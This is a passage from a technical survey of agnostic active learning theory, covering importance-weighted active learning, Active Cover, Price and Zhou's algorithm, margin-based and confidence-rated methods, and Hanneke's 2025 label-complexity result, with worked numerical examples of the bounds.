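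With this choice of τ, the VC dimension is of order ε^(−k/(s(1+b))), again up to logarithms. Since α = b/(1 + b), the factor (1/ε)^(2−2α) in RobustCAL's bound equals ε^(−2/(1+b)). Multiplying the two gives a label bound of

θ·ε^(−(2s+k)/(s(1+b))),

up to logarithmic factors, for an error within order ε of the Bayes error. With two features, two derivatives and b = 1, this is θ·ε^(−1.5), and the corresponding passive bound is ε^(−2). With ten features the exponents are −3.5 and −4. The number of labels rises steeply with the number of features in both cases, and the active learner still saves a factor of at most ε^(−α).

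Whether it saves that much depends on θ, which may grow as ε shrinks for a large class of networks. If θ is as large as ε^(−α), the active bound is no better than the passive one. The learner must also know s and b to choose the size of the network, so NeuralCAL, unlike RobustCAL, depends on the noise parameters. Zhu also obtains exponential label savings by letting neural networks abstain on uncertain examples.

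## Importance weighting: unbiased error estimates, and learning without elimination

The algorithms so far request every label inside the region of disagreement and none outside it. With importance weighting, the learner instead chooses a probability p for each example, requests the label with that probability, and gives the example a weight of 1/p if the label is requested. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used this old statistical technique to build an agnostic active learner with a bound on the number of labels it requests. Their algorithm, IWAL, still eliminates classifiers, but importance weights later made it possible to learn without eliminating any.

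### Counting a label 1/p times

IWAL processes a stream of examples. For the t-th example it does the following:

1. Compute a probability p_t from the example and from everything seen so far.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability p_t.
3. On heads, request the label and store the example with weight 1/p_t. On tails, go on to the next example.

The weighted error of h after n examples is the total weight of the stored examples that h mislabels, divided by n. Here n includes the examples whose labels the learner skipped.

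This estimate is unbiased. An example that h mislabels adds 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds p · (1/p) = 1, just as if the learner had requested every label. An example that h labels correctly always adds nothing. This holds for every classifier and any rule that sets p, as long as p is above zero and the coin toss does not depend on the hidden label.

Weighting therefore corrects the bias that misled the learner in the earlier example, where h* erred on a region of probability 0.05 and its rival g erred on one of probability 0.20. If the learner requests every label in the first region and a tenth of the labels elsewhere, then in 20,000 examples it sees about 1,000 mistakes by h* and only about 400 by g. But each mistake by g counts ten times, so the weighted error is about 0.05 for h* and 0.20 for g.

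Importance weighting increases the variance of the error estimate. For a classifier with true error e and a constant request probability p, the contribution of one example has variance e/p − e². With e = 0.10, this is 0.09 if p = 1 and 0.99 if p = 0.1. Over 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the weighted error rises from 0.009 to 0.031, and at p = 0.1 each mistake on a requested label adds one percentage point to the estimate. The learner requests about 100 labels, but the unweighted error on 100 randomly chosen examples would have a standard deviation of 0.030, so the learner gains nothing. It can gain only if p is high for examples whose labels matter for comparing classifiers and low for the rest.

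### A bound for dependent samples

The terms of the weighted error are not independent, because an early label can change p for later examples and so change their weights. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not apply. But whatever happened before, the expected contribution of the next example is still err(h). If we subtract err(h) from each contribution, the running total is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings from fair bets also form a martingale, even if each stake depends on earlier results.

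Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales. If no step is larger than c, the total after n steps exceeds λc√n in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−λ²/2). Here a step can be as large as 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest probability the learner ever uses. With the union bound, Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that with probability at least 1 − δ, all N classifiers have a weighted error within

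(√2/p_min) · √( ln(2N/δ) / n )

of their true error. If p_min is a fixed positive number, this shrinks to zero as n grows, so the classifier with the lowest weighted error approaches ν under any rule for p.

The bound is a poor guide to sample sizes. For N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 20,000, it is 0.033 if p_min = 1 and 0.33 if p_min = 0.1. Offsetting this tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many examples, although the variance in the example above rose only elevenfold. The two factors differ because Azuma's inequality depends only on the size of the largest possible step, however rarely that step occurs.

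### Setting p from the surviving classifiers

IWAL avoids the factor 1/p_min by keeping a version space and bounding only differences between the classifiers still in it. It also covers classifiers that output a score z between −1 and 1 instead of a label. A loss function gives each score a penalty between 0 and 1, for example half the distance between z and the true label y. Here h* is the classifier with the lowest expected loss, L(h*).

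For each example, p is the largest difference in loss between any two survivors, over both possible labels. Suppose the survivors' scores on an example range from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the loss just described, their losses differ by at most 0.1 whichever label is true, so p = 0.1. Under the 0–1 loss, p is 1 if the survivors disagree and 0 if they agree, so no coin toss is needed, and IWAL requests labels exactly where the survivors disagree, as CAL does.

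This choice of p keeps the weights harmless. When p = 0.1, a requested label counts ten times, but the survivors' losses differ by at most 0.1, so the weighted difference is at most 1. The martingale for the difference between two survivors therefore never takes a step larger than 2. Azuma's inequality and a union bound over all pairs and all n show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted difference is always within

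Δ_n = √( (8/n) · ln(2n(n+1)N²/δ) )

of the true one. The conference paper counts only the survivors in N. Since the survivors depend on the data, the union bound has to cover the whole class, as it does in the longer version, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008).

After n examples, IWAL removes each classifier whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest among the survivors by more than Δ_n. Let L_n be the weighted loss and ĥ the survivor that minimizes it. If h* has survived so far, then

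L_n(h*) − L_n(ĥ) ≤ L(h*) − L(ĥ) + Δ_n ≤ Δ_n,

because no classifier has a lower expected loss than h*. So h* stays, and by induction it always does. For N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 20,000, Δ_n is 0.12, almost four times the threshold 2γ for an ordinary sample of that size.

The bound on differences fails for eliminated classifiers. On an example with p = 0.1, an eliminated classifier's loss may differ from h*'s by 1, and the weight multiplies this difference to 10. IWAL therefore needs elimination to control its variance, and it has no reliable estimate for deciding whether to readmit a classifier later.

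The expected number of requests in a stream of n examples is at most

4θK · ( L(h*)·n + O(√(n·ln(Nn/δ))) ),

where θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient for losses. K measures how differently the loss reacts to a change of score under the two labels. It is 1 for the 0–1 loss and at most 1 + e^B for the logistic loss with scores between −B and B. For the hinge loss, the usual penalty in support vector machines, K is infinite and the bound says nothing. No active learner can avoid the linear term in general. For the 0–1 loss, a passive learner reaches an excess error of about √(dν/n) after n examples, and substituting this for ε in the lower bound dν²/ε² gives νn. The other term is larger than in DHM's bound, where it grows only like log²n.

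Beygelzimer and colleagues tested IWAL on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, using linear separators and the logistic loss. After 2,000 training images, it did about as well on test images as a learner that saw all the labels, while requesting less than a third of them. They simplified the version space and also tried a smaller threshold than the proof requires. A second version replaced the surviving classifiers with ten decision trees trained on the first tenth of the data, and kept the request probability p at or above 0.1. This version eliminated no classifiers and matched passive learning with 65.6% of the labels.

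### Why elimination is risky

In 2010 Beygelzimer and colleagues, now including Daniel Hsu and Tong Zhang, argued against using version spaces at all. One objection is that elimination is irrevocable. As with DHM, a single inexact training run can eliminate h*, and so can a modelling error, such as assuming that a drifting distribution is fixed. Later labels may then never reveal the mistake.

They also object that the data are hard to reuse, partly because some labels are inferred. Another reason is that labels collected for linear separators come mostly from regions where good linear separators disagree. The sample may contain almost no points from regions where good decision trees disagree, and there is no way to correct for this using the sample. Finally, searching within a version space appears intractable for neural networks and decision trees.

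### Keeping every classifier available

The 2010 algorithm answers these objections by combining IWAL's weights with the two forced classifiers of DHM. For the k-th example x it does the following:

1. Find the classifier h in H with the lowest weighted error so far.
2. Find the classifier h′ with the lowest weighted error among those that disagree with h on x.
3. Let G be the weighted error of h′ minus that of h. If G is at most √b + b, where b = C·ln k/(k − 1), set p = 1. Otherwise choose a smaller p, roughly proportional to b·(1/G² + 1/G).
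4. Request the label with probability p and store it with weight 1/p.

The algorithm ends by returning the classifier in H with the lowest weighted error. It never removes a classifier from H or infers a label, so h* can regain the lowest weighted error after another classifier has had a lower one. The only constraint in training is that h′ must disagree with h on x.

C is a constant that controls how readily the algorithm requests labels. With the settings from the paper's experiments, including C = 8, an example with G = 0.2 has p = 0.25 after 10,000 examples and p = 0.03 after 100,000. If the algorithm is wrong about a region containing 5% of the data, and G stays at 0.2 there, it still receives about 330 labels from that region between the 10,000th and 100,000th examples. These labels let it discover the mistake, though they become less frequent as more examples arrive.

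Uniform convergence still has two uses in this algorithm: it determines how p depends on G, and it bounds the error of the final classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every h in H, the weighted difference êrr(h) − êrr(h*) lies within

√(ε_n/P) + ε_n/P

of the true difference err(h) − ν. Here ε_n is of order ln(nN/δ)/n, and P is the lowest p among the examples on which h and h* disagree. Since the proof takes the variance into account, 1/P appears under the square root in the main term, unlike in the bound from Azuma's inequality. The bound is loose for classifiers that differ from h* where p is low, but the algorithm can afford this because such classifiers are far behind.

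To show that the returned classifier ĥ is good, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that p was at least 1/2 wherever ĥ and h* disagree. Suppose instead that they disagree on some x that had a lower p:

- The low p means that every classifier that disagreed with the leader about x was far behind at that time.
- By induction h* was close to the leader, so it must have agreed with the leader about x.
- ĥ disagreed with h* about x, so ĥ was one of the classifiers far behind.
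- By the deviation bound, err(ĥ) is then well above ν, and ĥ must still be behind h* at the end.

The last point contradicts the choice of ĥ, which has the lowest weighted error. With P at least 1/2, the deviation bound limits the excess error of ĥ to

√(2C·ln n/(n − 1)) + 2C·ln n/(n − 1),

about the same as for a passive learner with n labels.

The proof requires a much larger C than the experiments used. Even for 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, C must be about 290. But too small a C does less damage here than in DHM, because it makes the estimates noisier and label requests rarer without removing h* from consideration.

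#### More labels in exchange for recovery

The algorithm makes at most about

2θνn + O(θ√(C·n·ln n))

requests in n examples, apart from smaller terms. When ν = 0, this grows like √n, where DHM needs only a power of log n. Under the Bernstein condition with exponent α, the bound is of order n^(1−α/2), up to logarithms. For α = 1/2 that is n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) for a localized elimination threshold. So the known guarantees for learning without elimination are weaker, even though the lower bounds do not show that they have to be.

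In experiments with decision trees, the number of labels saved depended on the data. Beygelzimer and colleagues replaced exact minimization with a standard tree-learning program and obtained h′ by changing the label of a single leaf. On the low-noise KDD Cup 1999 data, the active learner needed far fewer labels than a passive one to reach the same test error. The saving was moderate for classifying all ten handwritten digits and minimal for telling 3s from 5s. In all three tasks, active and passive learners had about the same error after seeing the same number of examples, even though the tree-learning program only approximated the minimization.

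#### Can another learner reuse the labels?

A weighted sample gives unbiased error estimates for any classifier, including one from a class that the learner never considered. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) tested whether this makes the sample reusable, meaning that a different kind of learner does better with it than with a random sample of labels. Sometimes it did, but they argue that no method can guarantee this for every learner. To use fewer labels overall, an active learner must request fewer in some regions, and a second learner that needs labels there would do better with a random sample, because weighting removes the bias but doesn't replace the missing labels.

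Large weights can also harm the trained classifier directly. In one artificial dataset, two dense clusters lay inside a ring of scattered outliers with the opposite labels. A linear classifier selected the examples, and van Tulder and Loog then trained a classifier with curved boundaries on them. It did consistently worse than when trained on random samples, often because one outlier had a very large weight. They found this failure hard to produce, and it did not occur with linear classifiers. Weighting therefore only partly answers the reuse objection, because the estimates are right on average but may be too noisy to be useful.

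### Active Cover: choosing the request probabilities by optimization

The 2010 algorithm sets p = 1 wherever two about equally good classifiers disagree, even if the label would reveal little. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) introduced Active Cover, which searches for the lowest request probabilities that still allow reliable comparisons.

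It works in epochs. At the start of each one, it finds the classifier ĥ with the lowest error on the stored data and defines a set of good classifiers, whose error is within a threshold of ĥ's. Outside the region R where good classifiers disagree, it stores inferred labels. Inside R, it chooses p(x) to minimize the average of 1/(1 − p(x)), which favors low probabilities, subject to a condition for every h in H:

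E[ 1{x is in R and h(x) ≠ ĥ(x)} / p(x) ] ≤ b(h).

The left side bounds the variance of the comparison between h and ĥ. If h disagrees with ĥ on 2% of all examples, all of them in R, the left side is 0.04 for p = 0.5 and 0.2 for p = 0.1. The allowance b(h) grows with the error of h, because a rough estimate is enough to identify a poor classifier. A separate lower limit on p inside R prevents extreme weights.

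Each classifier has its own condition, so there are too many to check individually. Active Cover starts with no conditions, then repeatedly finds the classifier whose condition is most violated, using the training subroutine, and raises p where that classifier disagrees with ĥ. The classifiers it finds form the "cover" in its name.

Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, h* is in the good set in every epoch. All inferred labels then agree with h*, so any false ones favor h* over other classifiers, as in Oracular CAL. Active Cover recomputes the good set from all of H, so a classifier can return to it, and the set is not strictly a version space. But inferred labels remain in the data, so if h* ever leaves the good set, false labels may count against it from then on.

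With this partial return to elimination, the number of requests again grows only logarithmically when ν = 0. Under the Bernstein condition it is of order n^(2(1−α)/(2−α)), which is the best possible rate when θ is bounded. The optimization can save many more requests on particular problems. In one such problem, most labels are coin flips, and on each example with such a label a single classifier disagrees with all the others, so the label is evidence about that classifier alone. A few other examples split the class in half and reveal h*. Active Cover learns to request mainly these and makes on the order of √n requests, while the 2010 algorithm and Oracular CAL make on the order of n.

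However, the constants in the proof are impractical. For 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the threshold for the good set falls below 1 only after about 30 billion examples, and until then every classifier counts as good. Huang and colleagues therefore tested an online approximation with adjustable constants and a cover of fixed size.

Their 2015 experiments were the first broad comparison of agnostic active learners that need only a training subroutine. They used 22 datasets of between a thousand and a million examples, with nine random orderings of each. The learners trained on 80% of the data, with budgets from 10 to 10,240 labels, and were tested on the rest. The score is the area under the curve of test error against the log of the number of labels. The table gives the average reduction in this area relative to a passive learner with default settings. The error-scaled versions use a lower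 threshold for G when the estimated error is low.

| Algorithm | Best settings for each dataset | One setting for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cover, online version | 16.11% | 7.22% |
| 2010 algorithm | 14.66% | 8.63% |
| 2010 algorithm, error-scaled | 15.52% | 7.55% |
| 2010 algorithm with inferred labels | 15.86% | 9.45% |
| 2010 algorithm with inferred labels, error-scaled | 15.49% | 8.07% |
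| Passive learning | 9.50% | 7.18% |

The second column is closer to practice, because tuning the settings for each dataset takes labelled data that an active learner does not have. In that column, Active Cover barely beat a well-tuned passive learner. The best method was a variant of the 2010 algorithm that stores inferred labels as Oracular CAL does, so dropping those labels for safety made results slightly worse on average. The two versions without inferred labels did badly with few labels but did best after about a hundred. Results also varied widely between orderings of the same data.

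### Price and Zhou: reducing weights instead of eliminating

*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) puts weights on the classifiers instead of the labels. Every classifier starts with weight 1. Whenever it contradicts a requested label, the algorithm multiplies its weight by e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. A classifier that makes 100 more mistakes than h* has 37% of the weight of h*, and one that makes 1,000 more has 0.005%. No weight reaches zero, and a few wrong labels reduce the weight of h* only slightly.

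The weights also determine which labels the algorithm requests. The classifiers vote on each example in proportion to their weights, and r(x) is the minority's share of the vote. A label is most informative where r(x) is high. The algorithm draws its queries at random from the examples where r(x) exceeds some threshold, because if it always queried the example with the highest r(x), a little noise there could mislead it every time. The choice of threshold balances informative queries against the risk that noise is concentrated among them. Unlike the earlier algorithms, this one must know the distribution of unlabelled examples and be able to query any example.

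#### Comparison with the best possible learner

Price and Zhou compare their algorithm with the best possible active learner for the given class and distribution of examples, whereas the baseline in bounds based on θ is passive learning. Let m* be the number of queries that the best learner needs. Suppose we draw the target at random according to the current weights, and no small cluster of similar classifiers holds more than 80% of the total weight. A learner that received the majority's label at every query would give the same answer whatever the target was, so it would be right at most 80% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it must therefore receive a minority label on at least one query with probability at least 19%. Without noise, this means that its queries have an average r(x) of at least 0.19/m*, so some examples are worth querying.

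When queries are this informative, the logarithm of h*'s share of the total weight rises on average by order 1/m* per query. It starts at −ln N and cannot exceed 0, so on the order of m*·ln N queries are enough.

The argument breaks down when most of the weight lies in the wrong cluster. Suppose h₁ has 90% of the weight, h₂ has almost all the rest, and h* has one millionth. The algorithm then queries examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and h* may do worse than h₁ on those examples. To keep h* from being permanently ignored, the algorithm halves the influence of any dominant cluster when it chooses queries and adds the cluster's center to a list of candidates. With high probability, one of the first O(log(N/δ)) candidates is close to h*.

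The last stage does use hard elimination to pick one of these candidates. It compares two candidates that differ on more than three times the error allowed for the best one, requests labels for random examples on which they differ, and removes the one that is wrong on at least half of them. If the best candidate is one of the two, it errs on less than a third of the examples on which they differ. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 96 labels per comparison keep the chance of removing it below δ/10. Elimination is practical here because the list is short and each comparison has a clear margin.

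Altogether the algorithm needs at most on the order of

(m* + log(1/δ)) · log(N/δ)

queries, where N can be the size of a set of classifiers that comes within ν of every member of H. The gain over disagreement-based methods can be exponential. In one noise-free example, 1,024 classifiers differ on 1,034 points. Ten of the points spell out the classifier's number in binary, and each of the others singles out one classifier. Since the classifiers disagree on all the points, a learner guided only by disagreement samples them more or less evenly and rarely hits the useful ten. Price and Zhou's algorithm goes straight to them.

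#### The noise condition and the hardness result

The guarantee holds only if ε is at least a constant times ν. Some such condition is natural, because the lower bound of dν²/ε² means that any learner needs many labels when ε is much smaller than ν. But the constant in the proof is at least 27,000, so for ε = 0.01 the best classifier may err on at most one example in 2.7 million. The benchmark m* also favors the algorithm, because it is defined for a harder problem, with at least 300 times as much noise and a target ε 30 times smaller. By contrast, the decision-tree learner of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues achieves an error within a factor of 1 + ε of ν for any ε > 0, and it uses elimination throughout.

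No efficient algorithm can improve the log N factor in general. Price and Zhou prove that it is NP-hard to find a query strategy within a factor of c·log N of the optimum for some constant c > 0, even without noise. They translate the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element, into a learning problem. Particular classes can be easier. For thresholds on a line, the same algorithm needs only about log(1/ε)·log log(1/ε) queries for a fixed δ.

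Its running time is polynomial in the number of classifiers, because it updates a weight for each one. This is as impractical for large classes as listing a version space. The 2010 algorithm also keeps every classifier available, but it needs only two training runs per example.

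## Requesting labels in only part of the region of disagreement

The elimination algorithms described so far treat an example as disputed even if only one surviving classifier dissents. This wastes labels when different classifiers dissent on different examples. In the finite class used to illustrate a large θ, each other classifier disagrees with h* on only one example, yet every example is disputed.

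In *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction*, Chicheng Zhang attributes this caution to how the proofs work. On a random sample from the whole region of disagreement, h* remains the best of the surviving classifiers. A learner that skips part of the region loses this property and needs another way to avoid eliminating h*. Active Cover skips disputed examples at random and corrects for this with weights. The algorithms in this section choose a part of the region that they can skip with little harm, without using weights.

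### A band around the current separator

Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007), in *Margin Based Active Learning*, showed how to do this for linear separators through the origin. Such a separator is a unit vector w that labels x by the sign of w·x, and |w·x| is the distance of x from the separating plane. Suppose the examples are uniformly distributed in the unit ball in d dimensions and there is no noise. Each round then works as follows:

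1. Find a separator ŵ that fits all the labels requested so far.
2. Draw unlabelled examples and discard those at distance b or more from the plane of ŵ.
3. Request labels for the others until the round has enough of them, then begin the next round with b about half as large.

How narrow the band for requesting labels can be depends on where the separators that fit the labels disagree with ŵ. Suppose that each of them differs from ŵ on at most 1% of examples, so its plane is tilted by at most 0.031 radians from that of ŵ. As in the analysis of A², the region of disagreement is then essentially a band of half-width 0.031 around the plane of ŵ. In 100 dimensions, it contains about 25% of all examples. But any single separator disagrees with ŵ mostly much closer to the plane, because a point at the outer edge of the band changes sides only if the plane tilts exactly in its direction.

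In 10,000 dimensions, the region of disagreement covers nearly all examples. A band of half-width 0.006 contains only about 5% of all examples, but at least 98% of the disagreements between ŵ and any single one of these separators fall inside it.

The proof splits the error of a separator w into two parts:

err(w) = P(band)·err_band(w) + P(w errs outside the band),

where err_band(w) is the error rate of w inside the band. Balcan, Broder and Zhang choose b of order 1/√d times the current error, with a small logarithmic correction. The mistakes outside the band then use up at most half of the error allowed after the round. The band's probability shrinks in proportion to the allowed error, so err_band(w) has to reach only a nearly constant level, about 0.3%, in every round. Each round therefore needs on the order of d labels, and the total is about d·log(1/ε), up to smaller logarithmic factors.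 A band wide enough to cover the whole region of disagreement leads to d^(3/2)·log(1/ε).

The constants partly offset this gain. In 100 dimensions, the proof for the wide band requires the error inside the band to be as low as 0.7%. The guarantee for the narrow band becomes better at roughly 400 dimensions.

In Dasgupta's example of four groups on a line, a learner that always requests labels near its boundary can get stuck. This cannot happen under the uniform distribution, because a separator that differs noticeably from ŵ also differs from it inside the band. The learner also narrows the band only after the error has fallen.

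#### Noise and other distributions

For noisy labels, Balcan, Broder and Zhang assume that h* is the Bayes classifier and that the learner knows the parameters of a noise condition like those described earlier. In each round, the learner looks for a separator that makes few mistakes on the labels from the latest band. Such a separator could still do badly outside the band, so the learner considers only separators within a certain angle of the previous one. These separators take the place of a version space, and h* survives if it is among them. The learner computes the angle from the noise parameters, so h* may be excluded if those parameters are wrong.

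Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, extended the method to isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as for Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex sets. It is isotropic if its mean is zero and its features are uncorrelated with variance 1. For any c > 0, Balcan and Long prove that there is a constant C, independent of the dimension, with the following property: two separators at a small angle t disagree outside a band of half-width C·t with probability at most c·t. (Features here have a typical size of 1, compared with 1/√d in the unit ball, so the band width has no factor 1/√d.)

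Choosing b this way requires knowing the distribution. For noise-free data, Balcan, Broder and Zhang also describe a version that finds the width by testing. The learner starts with a narrow band, labels everything outside it with ŵ's predictions, and trains a new separator. If this separator does badly on a separate random sample with real labels, the learner widens the band and tries again.

### A predictor that may abstain

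*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) generalizes the band to any hypothesis class, distribution and kind of noise. It uses a confidence-rated predictor, which labels an example + or − or abstains. The learner requests labels only where the predictor abstains.

The predictor receives the version space V, a pool of m unlabelled examples z₁, …, z_m and an error guarantee η. It must not contradict any classifier in V on more than a fraction η of the pool, where abstaining does not count as a contradiction. If h* is in V, the guarantee covers it, even though the learner has not identified it.

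The predictor may also randomize. For each z_i, let p_i be the probability that it predicts +, q_i the probability that it predicts −, and u_i the probability that it abstains. Zhang and Chaudhuri choose these numbers with a linear program:

minimize u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m

subject to p_i + q_i + u_i = 1 for every i, no negative probabilities, and, for every h in V,

(sum of q_i over all i with h(z_i) = +) + (sum of p_i over all i with h(z_i) = −) ≤ ηm.

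The left side of the last condition is the expected number of pool examples on which the predictor contradicts h. The program always has a solution, because a predictor that abstains on every example never contradicts any h.

When η = 0, the predictor has to abstain on the whole region of disagreement, and only there. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that a predictor that never contradicts h* can serve as the query rule of an active learner. When η > 0, the predictor can abstain less. In the finite class mentioned above, with 1,000 equally likely examples, η = 0.001 is enough to eliminate abstention, because using h*'s label everywhere contradicts each rival on only one example. With η = 0.0005, the best predictor abstains with probability one half on every example.

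Requesting labels in only part of the region of disagreement gains almost nothing for thresholds. Suppose the surviving thresholds range from 0.4 to 0.6 on uniform data and η = 0.02. The predictor can predict − up to 0.42 and + from 0.58, since this disagrees with each surviving classifier on at most 2% of examples. It still abstains on 16% of examples, compared with 20% for η = 0. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no predictor can do better here, because if two classifiers in V disagree on a fraction r of examples, the predictor has to abstain on at least a fraction r − 2η.

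### The epochs

The algorithm runs in epochs. At the start of epoch k, every classifier in V has excess error at most ε_k, and by the end this limit has halved. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Draw a fresh pool of unlabelled examples.
2. Run the predictor on the pool with η = ε_k/64. Let φ be its average abstention probability.
3. Draw examples from the pool with probabilities proportional to u_i, and request their labels.
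4. Remove the classifiers that do clearly worse than the best one on these labels.

Let Γ be the distribution of the examples drawn in step 3, and err_Γ(h) the error of h on it. Since Γ represents only a fraction φ of the pool, a rough comparison is enough. The algorithm aims for an excess error on Γ of

τ = ε_k/(8φ).

For ε_k = 0.064 and φ = 0.05, τ is 0.16.

In step 4, let ĥ be the classifier in V with the fewest mistakes on the n labels, and ρ̂(h, ĥ) the fraction of these examples on which h and ĥ disagree. The algorithm keeps h if

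êrr(h) − êrr(ĥ) ≤ τ/2 + σ + √(σ·ρ̂(h, ĥ)),

where σ = (8/n)·(2d·ln(2en/d) + ln(24/δ′)) and δ′ is the failure probability for this computation. The terms with σ are a uniform convergence bound on differences in error. As in the localized thresholds above, the allowance is smaller for classifiers that rarely disagree. If σ + √(σ·ρ̂(h, ĥ)) exceeds τ/6 for any remaining h, the algorithm repeats step 4 with a new sample twice as large. This lets it adapt to the noise without knowing ν.

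The number of epochs is known in advance, so the learner can reserve most of the failure probability for the later ones. The last epoch gets δ/2, the one before it δ/8, and the one before that δ/18. The shares sum to less than δ.

### An approximate cancellation

A² has no term like τ/2 because its survivors all give the same labels outside the region of disagreement, so their errors there cancel. Here survivors may disagree on examples whose labels the learner never requests, and h* may have a lower overall error than another survivor g partly because of those examples. On Γ, g can then have a lower error than h*. If the threshold consisted only of the terms with σ, it would shrink towards zero as the learner requested more labels, and h* would eventually fail the test, as happened with the learner that requested labels only in region A.

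Suppose h* is in V at the start of the epoch and the bounds hold, and let g be the classifier in V with the lowest error on Γ. Zhang and Chaudhuri limit how much h*'s error on Γ can exceed g's.

- Where the predictor makes a prediction and h* and g disagree, the prediction contradicts one of them. It contradicts each on at most a fraction ε_k/64 of the pool, so they disagree on at most ε_k/32 of the pool outside the part where it abstains.
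- On the full distribution h* is at least as good as g. The pool is large enough that all differences in error on it are within ε_k/32 of the true ones, so on the pool h* is worse than g by at most ε_k/32.
- The error on the pool is φ·err_Γ plus the error where the predictor does not abstain. Therefore φ·(err_Γ(h*) − err_Γ(g)) is at most ε_k/32 + ε_k/32 = ε_k/16.

Dividing by φ gives

err_Γ(h*) − err_Γ(g) ≤ ε_k/(16φ) = τ/2.

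Since ĥ cannot have a lower error on Γ than g, h* is at most τ/2 worse than ĥ there, which is the extra allowance in step 4. The uniform convergence bound then gives êrr(h*) − êrr(ĥ) ≤ τ/2 + σ + √(σ·ρ̂(h*, ĥ)), so h* stays in V. By induction, h* survives every epoch with probability at least 1 − δ. With the numbers above, h* can have an error on Γ up to 8 percentage points higher than that of g and still survive.

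The larger threshold also lets more bad classifiers survive, but their excess error stays well below the required ε_k/2. Step 4 leaves only classifiers with excess error at most τ on Γ, which contributes at most φτ = ε_k/8 to their excess error on the pool. The unqueried part adds at most ε_k/32, and the difference between the pool and the distribution adds at most another ε_k/32. Every survivor therefore has excess error at most 3ε_k/16.

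Zhang explains that a large η could bias the comparison so much that h* is removed from V or V stops shrinking, while an η close to zero means requesting labels in the full region of disagreement again.

### How many labels it saves

Let Φ(r, η) be the lowest abstention probability that a predictor can achieve with guarantee η against all classifiers within distance r of h*. For η = 0 this is the probability of the region of disagreement, so θ is the largest value of Φ(r, 0)/r. In the label bound of Zhang and Chaudhuri, the largest value over all epochs of

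Φ(2ν + ε_k, ε_k/256) / (2ν + ε_k)

takes the place of θ. The rest of the bound is the same as for DHM, d·(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε))·log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. The new ratio is never larger than θ at the corresponding cutoff, because a predictor that may make some errors never has to abstain more often.

For linear separators and isotropic log-concave data, the best known bound on θ is of order √d·log(1/r) at cutoff r, but Φ(r, η)/r is at most of order ln(r/η) in any dimension. The proof uses a predictor that abstains inside a band around the plane of h* and follows h* outside the band. Margin-based learning is thus a geometric special case of the general method.

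Without noise, Zhang and Chaudhuri need on the order of

ln(1/ε)·(d + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

labels, which matches the bound of Balcan and Long. The corresponding bound for disagreement-based learning is larger by a factor of about √d·ln(1/ε).

With noise, the advantage shrinks slightly as ε falls below ν, because the guarantee η = ε_k/256 becomes small relative to the radius r = 2ν + ε_k. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, ln(r/η) is about 10.8, compared with 5.5 without noise. The factor ν²/ε² remains, and the lower bound shows that it is unavoidable. Under the Bernstein condition with exponent α < 1, the algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2−2α)·ln(1/ε)·(d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) labels for these separators. Unlike the margin-based algorithms, it does not take the noise parameters as inputs.

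### The computational cost

The margin-based algorithm is efficient when there is no noise, because it only has to find a separator that fits the labels, which can be done by linear programming. With noise, it has to minimize the number of mistakes, and Balcan, Broder and Zhang left open how to do this efficiently in general.

The general algorithm needs far more computation. It has to keep V explicitly, and its linear program has a separate constraint for each way that classifiers in V can label the pool, up to (em/d)^d of them. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the prescribed pool in the last epoch has about 3.3 trillion unlabelled examples, and the bound on the number of constraints exceeds 10^119. Zhang calls keeping the candidate set computationally intractable and asks whether an implicit version space like DHM's could help.

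Efficient algorithms exist for more restricted problems. *Revisiting Perceptron* (Yan and Zhang) gives one for learning linear separators when the data is uniform on the unit sphere. It builds on the Perceptron, which adjusts a single separator whenever it makes a mistake. If noise flips each label with probability at most c < 1/2, the algorithm needs about d·ln(1/ε)/(1 − 2c)² labels and a running time of order d²/(ε(1 − 2c)³), up to logarithmic factors. For c = 0.1, the noise raises the label bound by a factor of about 1.6.

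## Hanneke's 2025 algorithm: fewer labels for every hypothesis class

Requesting labels in only part of the region of disagreement helps for some classes, such as linear separators, but not for thresholds. The label bound still multiplies ν²/ε² by a factor that depends on the class and the distribution, and if that factor is large enough, active learning has no proven advantage over passive learning. Every general analysis before 2025 had such a factor. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed it from the leading term, which dominates when ε is small compared with ν.

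### What the extra factor cost

When ε is much smaller than ν, a passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε² labels, and an active learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε². Ignoring constants, active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of 1/ν, which is 20 for ν = 0.05.

The bound for A² misses this goal by a factor of θ². Later algorithms came closer, but *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* notes that their bounds still depended on θ. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues quote one that Hanneke published in 2014:

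θ·(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε))·(d·log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)).

When ε is small, such analyses need θ only for radii above about ν, where θ is at most 1/ν. If θ reaches 1/ν, then θν² equals ν, and the leading term is no better than passive learning's.

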